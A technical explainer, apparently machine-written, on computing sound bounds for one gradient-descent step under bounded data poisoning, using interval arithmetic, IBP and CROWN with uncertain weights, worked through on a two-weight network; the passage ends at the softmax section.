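# Bounding one gradient descent update on poisoned data with intervals, affine forms and polynomials

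## The training step, the poisoned data and the bound to be computed

Data poisoning means deliberately altering training data to change the resulting model. An attacker who can edit a few records, or slip new ones into a public collection, may degrade the model's overall performance, force a wrong answer on one chosen input, or plant a backdoor, which causes errors only when a trigger pattern appears in the input. Many defences look for signs of known attacks and offer no guarantee against new ones. A certificate gives a bound on the trained model that holds for every alteration within an explicit limit on what the attacker may do to the data.

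For a neural network, the goal is to bound the vector of weights. Training on the unaltered data produces one sequence of weight vectors, called the nominal run. Altered data lead to other sequences, and trying them all is impossible because there are usually infinitely many permitted alterations. One can instead enclose every weight vector the run might have reached so far in a simple shape, work out where a single gradient step can send the points of that shape, and enclose the result in a simple shape again. Repeating this covers the whole of training. Any slack in the enclosure of one step carries over to the next, so it is important to bound the single step tightly.

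### One step of gradient descent

A feed-forward network with K layers turns an input x into an output ŷ by repeating two operations:

ẑ_k = W_k · z_(k−1) + b_k,  z_k = ReLU(ẑ_k)

Here z_0 is the input, W_k and b_k are the weights and biases of layer k, and ReLU(u) is the larger of u and 0. The last layer omits the ReLU, so the output is ŷ = ẑ_K. The parameter vector θ contains all weights and biases. A loss L(ŷ, y) measures how far the output is from the label y.

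Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) works through the training data in small batches. For a batch of b samples and a learning rate α, one step replaces θ by

θ_new = θ − (α/b) · Σ_i ∇_θ L(f(x_i, θ), y_i)

where f(x_i, θ) is the network's output on sample i. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, describe a framework (AGT for short) that carries an enclosure of the parameters through each training step, and they take this formula apart into stages. The forward pass computes ŷ for each sample. Next comes the gradient of the loss with respect to ŷ. Backpropagation carries that gradient back through the layers by the chain rule and yields the per-sample gradient, which is the gradient of the loss on one sample with respect to all parameters. The average of the per-sample gradients over the batch is the descent direction, and the update subtracts α times this direction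 from θ. Some training procedures also clip the per-sample gradients before averaging them. Optimisers such as Adam keep additional running quantities but go through the same forward and backward passes.

### What the attacker may change

A threat model is a set of datasets, T(D), that contains every version of the original dataset D that the attacker could bring about.

Under bounded poisoning, the attacker can alter up to n samples, changing the features of each by at most ε and its label by at most ν. Usually ε limits each feature separately, so the possible inputs fill a box of side 2ε centred on the original. For other ways of measuring distance, Sosnin and colleagues enclose the permitted region in such a box, which keeps the bound valid but makes it looser. The attack is called clean-label when ν = 0, because only features can change. If ε = 0, the attacker can change only labels.

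Under removal, up to n samples disappear from the data. Removal describes requests to delete personal records better than it describes an attack. It also shrinks the batch, so the average is over fewer samples.

Replacement poisoning lets the attacker replace up to n samples with arbitrary ones. Even one arbitrary sample can have an arbitrarily large gradient, so the step has no finite bound. Clipping the gradients makes the bound finite, and so does confining the injected samples to a bounded region, as Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) do in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*.

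These papers assume the attacker knows the architecture, the training data, the initial weights and the state of training at every step. This assumption doesn't change the calculation, because the bound already covers every permitted dataset, including whichever one such an attacker would pick.

Sosnin and colleagues simplify the budget n by letting the attacker make n new changes in every batch. An attacker who can alter only n samples in the whole dataset cannot have more than n of them in one batch, so the bound also holds against that attacker, though it may be much wider than necessary when training has many batches.

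### The reachable set and the parameter box

The reachable set contains every parameter vector that training can produce as the data range over T(D). A bound is sound if it holds under every permitted poisoning. A sound enclosure of the reachable set therefore contains every reachable vector, though it may also contain unreachable ones. If the enclosure is too wide, a model that withstands every permitted attack may go uncertified, but a vulnerable model is never certified. A method is complete if it also confirms every property that holds. *MIBP-Cert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) points out that computing tight bounds on the trained model is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, a level of difficulty that complexity theorists believe lies beyond NP. Because of this difficulty, nearly all work in the area aims only for soundness.

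The simplest enclosure is the parameter box, which contains the reachable set and consists of a lower and an upper bound for each parameter. It is useful because it limits what the attacker can do to the weights, whatever the attacker's goal. Let J be any measure of harm, such as the error on a test set or the score of a wrong class. Each permitted dataset leads to a parameter vector in the box, so the maximum of J over the box is at least its maximum over all permitted datasets. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024) use this inequality in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* to replace an intractable search over datasets with a search over weights, for which bounding tools already exist.

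At the start of training the box has zero width, since every run begins from the same initial weights. In the first step only the poisoned samples of the first batch can make a difference. From the second step onwards the weights themselves are uncertain, and every gradient depends on them, so even a perfectly clean batch no longer gives a single descent direction. The set to enclose is

{ θ − (α/b) · Σ_i ∇_θ L(f(x̃_i, θ), ỹ_i) : θ in the incoming box, (x̃, ỹ) a permitted version of the batch }

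The incoming box of weights accounts for all poisoning in earlier steps, and the altered batch accounts for poisoning in the current step. Leaving out either makes the bound unsound. Varying the data while holding the weights at their nominal values would miss the damage from earlier batches, which each later step carries forward, and varying only the weights would miss the attack on the current batch.

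Storing the past as a box loses precision because θ and the batch can then vary independently. The set includes pairs that no attacker could produce, such as a weight vector that takes the whole budget to reach, paired with a batch that contains n more changes. Lorenz and colleagues use the same recursion in *MIBP-Cert* and accept this loss because solving an exact description of all steps at once would take too much computation in practice.

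The bounds hold only if every run starts from the same initial parameters and uses the samples in the same order, so that a poisoned sample takes its original's place in the batch. The attacker must also be unable to influence hyperparameters such as the learning rate, the batch size or the number of steps. In practice, a certificate therefore applies to only one random seed, and anyone who reshuffles the data and retrains has to compute a new one. Sosnin and colleagues note that one could relax these assumptions within AGT, but this would require more computation and give looser bounds.

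### Interval arithmetic and dependency loss

Boxes call for arithmetic on intervals. If u lies in [a, b] and v lies in [c, d], then

u + v lies in [a + c, b + d]

u − v lies in [a − d, b − c]

u · v lies in [min(ac, ad, bc, bd), max(ac, ad, bc, bd)]

For u in [2, 4] and v in [−3, 2], for instance, the sum lies in [−1, 6], the difference in [0, 7] and the product in [−12, 8]. The endpoints cross in the second rule because the smallest difference pairs the smallest u with the largest v. Kearfott stresses in *Interval Computations*, an introductory survey, that each rule by itself gives exactly the range of the operation. A computer must also round the lower end down and the upper end up, or the result may omit a small part of the true range.

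Chaining the rules keeps the result sound. *FullCert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) states the general requirement that each operation g in the training computation have a set version G such that g(u) lies in G(U) whenever u lies in U. If every layer, loss and gradient operation meets this condition, so does the whole step.

Chaining does not keep the result exact, though. For x in [0, 1], the subtraction rule gives x − x the interval [0 − 1, 1 − 0] = [−1, 1], although the answer is 0 for every x. The rule uses only the endpoints, which don't record that both intervals stand for the same number, so it gives the range of x − x′ for two independent numbers in [0, 1]. This widening is called dependency loss, and it occurs when an uncertain quantity appears several times in a formula and each appearance is treated as independent.

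The interval bound therefore depends on how the expression is written. In Kearfott's example, evaluating x(x − 1) on [0, 1] gives [−1, 0], while the true range is [−1/4, 0]. Expanding the product to x² − x gives [−1, 1]. Completing the square gives (x − 1/2)² − 1/4, where x appears only once, and evaluating this form gives the exact range as long as the squaring step uses the fact that a square is never negative.

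Interval arithmetic can greatly overestimate a range even when the input interval is small. In *An Introduction to Affine Arithmetic*, Stolfi and de Figueiredo (2003) evaluate x(10 − x) for x in [3, 5] and get [15, 35], which is five times as wide as the true range [21, 25]. For x in [3.9, 4.1], the result is [23.01, 25.01], still five times as wide as the true range [23.79, 24.19]. They add that in a chain of computations, the overestimation factors of the individual steps tend to multiply.

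A gradient step is a long computation that uses many quantities more than once. A second-layer weight, for example, is used to compute ŷ, then again in the chain rule during backpropagation, and again in the update. Hidden units also share inputs. Lorenz and colleagues give a small example in *MIBP-Cert* with two inputs, x1 and x2, each in [0, 2], and the output ReLU(x1 − x2) − ReLU(x1 + x2). Interval arithmetic bounds each term separately, which puts the first in [0, 2], the second in [0, 4] and the output in [−4, 2]. But neither input can be negative, so x1 − x2 never exceeds x1 + x2 and the output never exceeds 0. The exact range is [−4, 0], so the output cannot reach the top third of the computed interval.

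Boxes are one example of an abstract domain, a family of simple sets that can enclose sets too complicated to store. Choosing a domain means trading tightness against computation. A box needs two numbers per parameter, and according to Sosnin and colleagues, the interval version of a matrix operation takes at most four times as much computation as the ordinary one. A polytope, a region defined by linear inequalities, can also express that two parameters rise and fall together, but each step then requires solving a set of convex optimisation problems. Constraints that include yes-or-no variables can describe the step exactly, but finding the extreme values under them is NP-hard. Affine forms and their polynomial extensions lie between boxes and exact constraints. Training is unusually demanding for all of these domains because each layer multiplies uncertain inputs by uncertain weights. Lorenz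 and colleagues chose intervals for *FullCert* partly for their speed and partly because they are easy to multiply, unlike general polytopes.

### From test-time robustness to training

Ramon Moore formalised interval analysis in the 1960s. Machine learning researchers began using it widely around 2018 to study test-time robustness, where the attacker alters the input to a trained network but does not interfere with training. Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes lower and upper bounds layer by layer. CROWN, from the same year, bounds the output by linear functions passed backwards through the layers. Both methods assume the weights are known exactly. According to *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker, 2026), Wicker and co-authors relaxed this assumption from 2020 by propagating bounds through networks with interval weights, and extended the technique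 to gradients in 2022. Being able to bound gradients when the weights are uncertain made it possible to bound a training step.

Two groups did so in June 2024. *FullCert* lets the attacker shift every training sample within ε and also perturb the test input. The first AGT paper limits the attacker to n samples but also allows those samples to be arbitrary. It offers a version of CROWN for interval weights as well as plain intervals. In December 2024, *MIBP-Cert* replaced interval arithmetic inside each step with an exact optimisation problem and kept the box only between steps.

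Sosnin, Mueller and colleagues (2025) published the first AGT paper in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, and Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2025) presented *MIBP-Cert* at NeurIPS. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2026) then published a longer account of AGT, which also covers removal and replacement, in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. In February 2026, Sosnin and colleagues introduced a method that does not use a box between steps. It encodes all of training and testing as a single program and gives sound and complete answers, so far for small linear models. Outside security, Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker use AGT to bound how much worse a model may do on new data than on its training data.

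### The running example

One network, small enough to check by hand, serves for all the methods that follow. It has one input, one hidden unit and no biases:

ŷ = w2 · ReLU(w1 · x), with loss (ŷ − y)²

Some training has already taken place, and every point in the parameter box with w1 in [0.9, 1.1] and w2 in [0.4, 0.6] counts as a possible starting point. The batch holds sample A, with x = 1 and y = 1, and sample B, with x = 0.05 and y = 1. The attacker can change x by up to ε = 0.1 in at most one sample (n = 1) and cannot change the labels (ν = 0). The learning rate is 0.1.

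The attacker can thus move A's input to any value in [0.9, 1.1] or B's input to any value in [−0.05, 0.15], but not both. If B's input becomes negative, the hidden unit switches off and B contributes nothing to either gradient.

For orientation, here is the step on clean data from the midpoint of the box, w1 = 1 and w2 = 0.5.

| Quantity | Sample A | Sample B |
|---|---|---|
| Input to the hidden unit, w1 · x | 1 | 0.05 |
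| Output ŷ | 0.5 | 0.025 |
| Loss gradient at the output, 2(ŷ − y) | −1 | −1.95 |
| Gradient for w2 | −1 | −0.0975 |
| Gradient for w1 | −0.5 | −0.04875 |

The gradient for w2 is the derivative of the loss with respect to the network's output, times the hidden unit's value. The gradient for w1 is the same derivative times w2 times x when the unit is on. Averaging the gradients over the two samples gives −0.274375 for w1 and −0.54875 for w2, and the update moves the weights to w1 = 1.0274375 and w2 = 0.554875.

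With the same starting weights, the new w2 is 0.563875 if the attacker raises the input of B to 0.15 and 0.55 if the attacker switches B off. Poisoning A has less effect, because the gradient of A for w2 changes only from −1 to −0.99 at either end of its range. When the starting weights are known, one poisoned sample can therefore spread the new w2 over an interval about 0.014 wide.

The incoming box contributes far more. With both samples clean and w1 starting at 1.1, the step takes w2 from 0.4 to about 0.467 and from 0.6 to about 0.643. A sound box has to contain both results, along with those of every other combination of starting weights and permitted inputs. The network is small enough that elementary calculus gives the exact range of each quantity, so the looseness of any computed interval is its width minus the width of the exact range.

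## Bounding the forward pass when inputs and weights are both uncertain

A training step starts with the forward pass, which computes the hidden values and the output ŷ for every sample in the batch. Bounding the update requires an interval for each of these values that holds for all weights in the parameter box and all inputs the attacker can choose. Altered labels do not affect this pass, because labels are first used in the loss.

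### From known weights to uncertain weights

In test-time certification, the weights W of a layer are known and only its input z is uncertain. If each entry of z lies within r of a midpoint m, the layer's output lies within |W|·r of W·m + b, where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. Computing this range takes two ordinary matrix products, and it is exact for each output because the sign of each weight determines which end of its input interval makes the output largest.

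During training the weights deviate from their midpoints as well. Let W = m_W + d_W and z = m_z + d_z, where d_W and d_z are the unknown deviations. Then

W·z = m_W·m_z + m_W·d_z + d_W·m_z + d_W·d_z

If the weights are known, d_W is zero and the remaining terms are linear in the unknowns. Uncertain weights make the last term a product of two unknowns, and the next layer multiplies the result by more uncertain weights. In the running example, ŷ = w2·w1·x whenever the hidden unit is on, so ŷ is a product of three uncertain numbers if the attacker poisons the sample. The sign of a weight may also be unknown, in which case we can no longer use it to choose which end of the input interval gives the bound.

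The true range of ŷ grows too when the weights are uncertain. If w1 and w2 stay at their midpoints, 1 and 0.5, poisoning sample A can move ŷ only within [0.45, 0.55], which has width 0.1. Over the whole parameter box, the range is [0.324, 0.726], about four times as wide. No method can remove that growth, because every value in the interval occurs for some permitted weights and input.

Training also adds a constraint of its own: the bound has to run for every sample at every step, so it must be cheap.

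### Multiplying two interval matrices

Let A and B be matrices whose entries are intervals, with product C_ij = Σ_k A_ik · B_kj. For each term, the endpoint method takes the smallest and largest of the four products of endpoints, then adds the lower ends and the upper ends separately. This gives the exact range of each entry of C, because no uncertain number occurs twice in its sum. Together, however, these ranges include matrices that no choice of A and B can produce, because different entries of C share factors and the method bounds each entry separately.

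The method is slow in practice. Multiplying two n × n interval matrices takes 8n³ multiplications, because each of the four endpoint products has to be rounded once down and once up (Nguyen, 2010, *Efficient implementation of interval matrix multiplication*). The method also can't use the optimised libraries that make ordinary matrix multiplication fast, because it has to find the smallest and largest of these products.

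Rump (1999), in *Fast and Parallel Interval Arithmetic*, avoids the search by storing each interval as a midpoint m and a radius r. The product then has

midpoint m_A · m_B

radius (|m_A| + r_A) · r_B + r_A · |m_B|

In the expansion of W·z above, the three terms that contain a deviation are at most |m_A|·r_B, r_A·|m_B| and r_A·r_B in size, and the radius is the sum of these bounds. The whole computation takes four ordinary matrix products. Two of them are for the midpoint, one rounded down and one rounded up, so that the radius can include the rounding error.

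For w1·w2, the midpoints are 1 and 0.5 and both radii are 0.1. The endpoint method gives the exact interval, [0.9 · 0.4, 1.1 · 0.6] = [0.36, 0.66]. Rump's method gives the midpoint 0.5 and the radius 1.1 · 0.1 + 0.1 · 0.5 = 0.16, or [0.34, 0.66]. The exact interval is centred on 0.51, but Rump's must be centred on the product of the midpoints, 0.5, so extending it up to 0.66 also extends it down to 0.34. For two positive intervals, Rump's upper end is always exact and its lower end is too low by 2·r_A·r_B, which is 0.02 here.

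Rump proves that the radius is never more than 1.5 times the exact one. A sharper bound uses the relative precision of each factor, which is its radius divided by the size of its midpoint, or 1 if the interval contains zero. For relative precisions e and f, the overestimation is at most

1 + e·f / (e + f)

The weights w1 and w2 have relative precisions 0.1 and 0.2, so the limit is 1 + 0.02/0.3, or about 1.067. The actual ratio, 0.16/0.15, equals this limit. The same limits hold for every entry of a matrix product, because addition causes no overestimation.

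Narrow intervals therefore lose almost no tightness unless they include zero, an exception that matters for neural networks. A hidden unit that may be switched off has a range of the form [0, u], whose relative precision is 1 however small u is. The same goes for a weight whose interval includes zero. Nguyen's worst-case example is [0, 2] · [0, 4], where the exact product is [0, 8] and Rump's method gives [−4, 8].

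On a real computer, rounding can reverse the comparison and make the midpoint-radius interval the narrower one. Rump multiplies [1.2, 1.4] by [9.1, 9.3] in two-digit decimal arithmetic. Rounded endpoints give [10, 14], while the midpoint-radius method gives [10.3, 13.7].

Nguyen's method is a compromise that splits any interval straddling zero into a symmetric part and a part on one side of zero, for instance [−0.4, 1] = [−0.4, 0.4] + [0, 0.6]. Multiplying by the symmetric part takes one matrix product and by the one-sided part eight, for a total of nine. The result is exact whenever one of the two factors does not straddle zero, and otherwise at most 1.18 times the exact width. For two independent quantities in [−0.4, 1], the exact range of the product is [−0.4, 1], while Nguyen's method gives [−0.64, 1] and Rump's gives [−0.82, 1].

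The factor of four that Sosnin and colleagues quote for interval matrix operations fits Rump's method, then, and not this one. But in the forward pass of a ReLU network there is often no need to choose. Hidden values are never negative, and Nguyen shows that if one factor is non-negative, four ordinary products suffice for the exact result. Writing W_L and W_U for the ends of the weight intervals, and the superscripts + and − for the positive and negative parts of a matrix, the layer's output before the bias lies between

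W_L⁺ · z_L + W_L⁻ · z_U and W_U⁺ · z_U + W_U⁻ · z_L

From the second layer onwards, computing exact endpoints therefore takes no more matrix products than Rump's approximation. The faster methods are more useful where both factors can have either sign, as in the first layer or in backpropagation.

### IBP on the running example

IBP needs only a rule for multiplying intervals to handle uncertain weights. Each layer multiplies the interval weights by the interval inputs, adds the interval biases, and applies ReLU to both endpoints, which is correct because ReLU never decreases.

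The attacker can alter only one of the two samples, so averaging over the batch later requires two bounds for each sample, one for the clean input and one for the poisoned input. If sample B is poisoned, x lies in [−0.05, 0.15] and w1 in [0.9, 1.1]. The four endpoint products are −0.045, −0.055, 0.135 and 0.165, so the input to the hidden unit lies in [−0.055, 0.165]. Applying ReLU gives [0, 0.165], and multiplying by w2 gives [0, 0.099].

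| Sample | Input x | Input to the hidden unit | ŷ with endpoints | ŷ with midpoint and radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, clean | 1 | [0.9, 1.1] | [0.36, 0.66] | [0.34, 0.66] |
| A, poisoned | [0.9, 1.1] | [0.81, 1.21] | [0.324, 0.726] | [0.274, 0.726] |
| B, clean | 0.05 | [0.045, 0.055] | [0.018, 0.033] | [0.017, 0.033] |
| B, poisoned | [−0.05, 0.15] | [−0.055, 0.165] | [0, 0.099] | [−0.0165, 0.099] |

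The third column uses endpoints, and the last column uses Rump's product in both layers. All the endpoint intervals for ŷ are exact because x, w1 and w2 each appear only once in the formula for the output, which rules out dependency loss. In this example, loosening starts only with the gradients.

Rump's product overestimates more here than a single multiplication would suggest. For the poisoned A, the interval is 5% too wide after the first layer and about 12% too wide after the second. For the poisoned B, it includes negative outputs, which no weights in the box can produce. Rump reports computational evidence that the overestimation does not build up over successive operations, with a typical factor of about 1.0 compared with endpoints, but also warns that the method is poorly suited to very wide intervals.

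In larger networks IBP is no longer exact, because hidden units share inputs and each additional layer can add dependency loss. Sosnin and colleagues note that both interval and CROWN bounds tend to weaken exponentially with depth.

### CROWN with interval weights

CROWN retains some of the connection between units by expressing the output as a linear function of the input. It needs a range [l, u] for the input ẑ of each hidden unit, which comes from bounding the earlier layers first. Over that range, two straight lines enclose the ReLU, a lower line L(ẑ) and an upper line U(ẑ):

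If l ≥ 0, the unit is always on, and both lines are ẑ itself.

If u ≤ 0, the unit is always off, and both lines are 0.

If l < 0 < u, the upper line is u·(ẑ − l)/(u − l), which joins the two ends of the curve, and the lower line is a·ẑ for any slope a from 0 to 1.

(Zonotopes enclose the ReLU in a related way, with a band between two parallel lines.)

Suppose we want an upper bound on the output, and the last layer multiplies the hidden value z = ReLU(ẑ) by a known weight c. Then c·z is at most c·U(ẑ) if c is positive and at most c·L(ẑ) if c is negative, because multiplying by a negative number reverses the inequality. CROWN then writes ẑ in terms of the previous layer's hidden values and collects their coefficients. It uses the signs of these coefficients to choose the lines for that layer, and repeats the process back to the input. The result is a linear function of x, whose largest value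 over a box is easy to find.

Sosnin and colleagues extend this to uncertain weights by making the coefficients intervals. Suppose the coefficient c of a hidden value lies in [c_L, c_U] for all weights in the box. If the whole interval is positive, the upper line is right for every possible c, and if the whole interval is negative, the lower line is. The calculation continues with interval products and sums instead of ordinary ones. At the input, a final interval product with the box of possible inputs gives the bound.

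The extension is sound because it reduces to ordinary CROWN for any fixed weights in the box. The choice of lines is right for those weights because the coefficient has the same sign throughout the box, and the computed intervals contain the coefficients for those weights. The ranges [l, u] must also hold for every weight in the box.

In the running example, w2 is the coefficient of the hidden value and lies in [0.4, 0.6]. Three of the four cases keep the unit on, so the coefficient of x is [0.4, 0.6] · [0.9, 1.1] = [0.36, 0.66], and multiplying by x gives the same output intervals as IBP. For the poisoned B, the range [−0.055, 0.165] gives the upper line 0.75·(ẑ + 0.055). The largest possible output is then

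0.6 · 0.75 · 1.1 · 0.15 + 0.6 · 0.75 · 0.055 = 0.07425 + 0.02475 = 0.099

which is exact. The lower end depends on the slope of the lower line. A common rule picks slope 1 when the range extends further above zero than below, as it does here, and this gives 0.66 · (−0.05) = −0.033. Slope 0 would have given the exact answer, 0.

### When the sign of a coefficient is unknown

If c_L is negative and c_U positive, neither line works for every c. The upper line gives a valid upper bound on c·z only for positive c, and the lower line only for negative c. Sosnin and colleagues therefore stop the backward calculation at that unit and use a constant. Its value follows from the fact that z lies between ReLU(l) and ReLU(u) and is never negative. The largest value of c·z pairs the largest coefficient with the largest hidden value, and the smallest pairs the most negative coefficient with that same hidden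 value. The complete rule is:

| Coefficient c of the hidden value z | Replacement for c·z in an upper bound | Replacement for c·z in a lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Never negative | c · U(ẑ) | c · L(ẑ) |
| Never positive | c · L(ẑ) | c · U(ẑ) |
| Either sign | c_U · ReLU(u) | c_L · ReLU(u) |

The formulas in the first AGT paper do not give the last row. Following the original CROWN, the paper writes each line as α·(ẑ + β), a slope times a shifted input. For a coefficient of unknown sign, it sets the slope α to 0 and the shift β to the constant u. A line with slope 0 is always 0 in this notation, so u disappears and the unit contributes nothing to the bound. The proof in the appendix makes the same substitution.

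Suppose w2 in the running example instead lies in [−0.1, 0.1], while w1 stays in [0.9, 1.1] and x = 1. The output then ranges over [−0.11, 0.11]. Because w2, the coefficient of the hidden value, can be negative or positive, the printed formulas give [0, 0], which leaves out every possible output except 0. The table above gives the correct range.

The proof needs a second correction besides restoring the missing coefficient. Its lower bound uses l, the lower end of the hidden value, as the constant. Here l is 0.9, so the bound is the smallest value of [−0.1, 0.1] · 0.9, which is −0.09. But w1 = 1.1 and w2 = −0.1 give an output of −0.11, which is below that bound. When the coefficient can be negative, the lower bound also needs the upper end of the hidden value. For an activation function that can itself be negative, such as tanh, both bounds need the full interval product of [c_L, c_U] with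 the range of z.

*Abstract Gradient Training*, the longer account by Sosnin and colleagues, does not settle the matter, because its appendix repeats the output formula but omits the table of cases and refers to the first paper for details. The first paper does explain in words that a concrete bound replaces the lines for such a neuron, which agrees with the derivation here, so the mistake may be only in the notation. Software that followed the printed table literally would be unsound. The altered example, with w2 in [−0.1, 0.1], is a quick test for any implementation.

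### Why CROWN is sometimes looser than IBP

With known weights, matrix multiplication is associative, so (V·W)·x equals V·(W·x). Interval matrix multiplication is not associative. IBP multiplies forwards from the input, while CROWN multiplies backwards from the output, and the two orders can give intervals of very different widths.

Suppose a network has two inputs, x1 = 2 and x2 = 1, and one hidden unit that computes x1 − x2. The output weight v lies in [0.4, 0.6], and everything else is known. IBP computes a hidden value of exactly 1, so its output interval is [0.4, 0.6], which is the exact range. CROWN first multiplies v into the hidden unit's weights, which gives the coefficients [0.4, 0.6] for x1 and [−0.6, −0.4] for x2. It then treats the two uses of v as independent, so its output interval is [0.8, 1.2] + [−0.6, −0.4] = [0.2, 0.8], three times as wide as the exact range.

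Suppose the input is uncertain instead. A single x in [0.9, 1.1] feeds two hidden units that compute 2x and x, and the output is their difference. CROWN combines the coefficients to 2 − 1 = 1 and gets the exact range [0.9, 1.1]. IBP computes [1.8, 2.2] − [0.9, 1.1] = [0.7, 1.3], which is again three times as wide as the exact range. IBP's forward order drops the dependence between units that share an input. CROWN's backward order has a similar problem when a later weight multiplies several earlier quantities.

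For ReLU networks, one can avoid part of CROWN's looseness. A hidden value z is never negative, so c·z is at most c_U·z for every c in the interval, whatever the signs of c_L and c_U. An upper bound can therefore use c_U as the coefficient and choose the line by the sign of c_U. In the network with two inputs, this gives 0.6 · (2 − 1) = 0.6, the exact maximum. It also allows a line where the rule above uses a constant.

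The software library auto_LiRPA instead treats a network as a graph of operations in which the weights are inputs like any others, so linear bounds can apply to them directly. The product of two uncertain inputs then needs its own linear bounds. For perturbed weights, the library's example uses CROWN-IBP by default, which bounds the intermediate layers with IBP and uses the backward calculation only for the final output.

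### The measured comparison and the costs

Sosnin and colleagues compared IBP and CROWN on a public dataset of household electricity consumption with about two million samples and 11 features. They trained fully connected regression networks under a squared-error loss, ran AGT once with each method in the forward pass, and measured the average width of the parameter intervals at the end of training. The baseline network had one hidden layer of 64 neurons, and they varied its depth and width.

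CROWN gave narrower parameter intervals than IBP for the deeper networks, but IBP could be better for shallow, wide ones. The result for deeper networks fits the two small networks above, since each extra layer is another point at which IBP treats units that share inputs as independent. The figures describe complete training runs, in which small differences in the forward pass affect every later step, so they don't measure how much tighter the bounds on a single forward pass are. They also come from one dataset with few features.

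IBP and CROWN differ more clearly in how much computation they need. For a batch of b samples and a network with m layers of n neurons, IBP takes on the order of b·m·n² operations, the same as ordinary training apart from a constant factor of about four. CROWN takes on the order of b·m²·n³, because it bounds every layer in turn and for each one carries an n × n matrix of coefficients back through all the earlier layers. The coefficients depend on which units are on for a given sample, so samples cannot share them. The ratio between the two estimates is m·n, or 256 for four layers of 64 neurons. However, the CROWN estimate assumes n outputs. With one hidden layer and a single output, CROWN carries back only one row of coefficients and takes about as many operations as IBP.

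Sosnin and colleagues also report the time per training iteration for four tasks, comparing AGT as a whole with ordinary training.

| Task | AGT (seconds) | Ordinary training (seconds) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household electricity | 0.25 | 0.12 | 2.1 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Retinal scans (OCT-MNIST) | 0.96 | 0.10 | 9.6 |
| Steering angles for self-driving | 53 | 42 | 1.3 |

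They describe this as typically less than twice the time of ordinary training, which is true for two of the four tasks. The retinal scans took almost ten times as long. In the last two tasks, AGT bounded only the final dense layers because the earlier layers stayed fixed after pre-training, so the times are weak evidence of how long AGT would take on every layer of a large image model.

Except when comparing the two methods directly, Sosnin and colleagues computed both bounds at each iteration and kept the tighter one for each element. If both bounds are sound, the true value lies in both intervals and therefore in their intersection, which can be narrower than either if one method has the better lower end and the other the better upper end. For the poisoned B, CROWN with slope 1 gives [−0.033, 0.099] and IBP gives [0, 0.099], so the intersection is exact. Intersecting at every hidden layer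 also helps, because a narrower range [l, u] lets CROWN use tighter bounding lines. But if the CROWN bound wrongly excludes a possible output, as the printed formulas can, the intersection excludes it too, even when the IBP bound is correct.

CROWN could in principle also bound the backward pass, since it applies to any chain of functions that have linear bounds. But Sosnin and colleagues got their tightest results by using IBP or CROWN for the forward pass and only IBP for the backward pass, because linear bounds on the gradient of the loss tend to be loose, especially when the loss involves a softmax.

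## Bounding the gradient of the loss at the output

Backpropagation starts from the derivative of the loss with respect to the network's output. The forward pass gives an interval for the output, and the threat model gives one for the label. We need to use these to compute an interval for the derivative, whose width depends heavily on the loss function.

### Squared error

The derivative of (ŷ − y)² is 2(ŷ − y). If the output lies in [ŷ_L, ŷ_U] and the attacker can shift the label by up to ν, the derivative lies in

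[2(ŷ_L − y − ν), 2(ŷ_U − y + ν)]

The output and the label each appear once in the derivative, so this interval is exact whenever the output interval is. In the running example, sample A has label 1 and ν = 0. Its clean output range [0.36, 0.66] gives the derivative interval [−1.28, −0.68], and its poisoned range [0.324, 0.726] gives [−1.352, −0.548]. The derivative interval is twice as wide as the output interval, and an uncertain label would add 4ν to its width.

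For regression, Sosnin and colleagues argue that changing labels is a weaker attack than changing features when ε = ν, because a changed feature widens the bounds in both the forward and backward passes, while a changed label enters only in the backward pass. At the output of the running example, however, changing the label has the larger effect. Shifting A's label by 0.1 would give a derivative interval of width 1.0, compared with 0.804 for shifting its input by 0.1. This is because w1·w2 is at most 0.66, so the input change moves the output by at most 0.066, while the label moves by the full 0.1. Their argument works better for deep networks, where the computed bounds tend to magnify any change in the input.

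### Binary cross-entropy

A binary classifier can have a single output, the logit, which the sigmoid function σ(ŷ) = 1/(1 + e^(−ŷ)) converts into a probability p. With a label of 0 or 1, the binary cross-entropy loss is −(y·log p + (1 − y)·log(1 − p)), and its derivative with respect to the logit is σ(ŷ) − y. The sigmoid always increases, so the derivative lies in

[σ(ŷ_L) − y, σ(ŷ_U) − y]

and reaches both ends, as Lorenz and colleagues show in *FullCert*. The slope of the sigmoid is never more than 1/4. The derivative interval is therefore at most a quarter as wide as the logit interval, and it can never be wider than 1. Under squared error there is no such limit, so a very loose output bound produces an equally loose derivative.

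A training step doesn't need the value of the loss, but some certificates do. The main text of *FullCert* reverses the bounds on the loss when the label is 1. It takes the loss at the lower logit as the lower bound, but for this label the loss falls as the logit rises, so a logit in [0, 1] gives [0.693, 0.313]. The appendix correctly takes the smaller value as the lower bound and the larger as the upper bound. The error doesn't affect the derivative bound.

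### Hinge loss

The hinge loss, which support vector machines use, is max(0, 1 − y·ŷ) with labels −1 and 1. Its derivative is −y where y·ŷ is below 1, and 0 elsewhere. For y = 1 there are three cases:

If ŷ_U < 1, the derivative is exactly −1.

If ŷ_L ≥ 1, the derivative is exactly 0.

Otherwise, the derivative lies in [−1, 0].

The cases for y = −1 are the mirror image. The table shows all three losses applied to the output intervals of the running example, with label 1 throughout. The two classification losses take the output as a logit or score.

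| Sample | Output ŷ | Squared error | Binary cross-entropy | Hinge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, clean | [0.36, 0.66] | [−1.28, −0.68] | [−0.411, −0.341] | −1 |
| A, poisoned | [0.324, 0.726] | [−1.352, −0.548] | [−0.420, −0.326] | −1 |
| B, clean | [0.018, 0.033] | [−1.964, −1.934] | [−0.496, −0.492] | −1 |
| B, poisoned | [0, 0.099] | [−2, −1.802] | [−0.500, −0.475] | −1 |

With the hinge loss, the derivative is known exactly at this stage because every possible output is below 1. When an output interval contains values on both sides of 1, the derivative interval has width 1, however narrow the output interval is.

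### The tight bound on softmax

With m classes, the network has one logit per class, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p_i = exp(ŷ_i) / Σ_j exp(ŷ_j)

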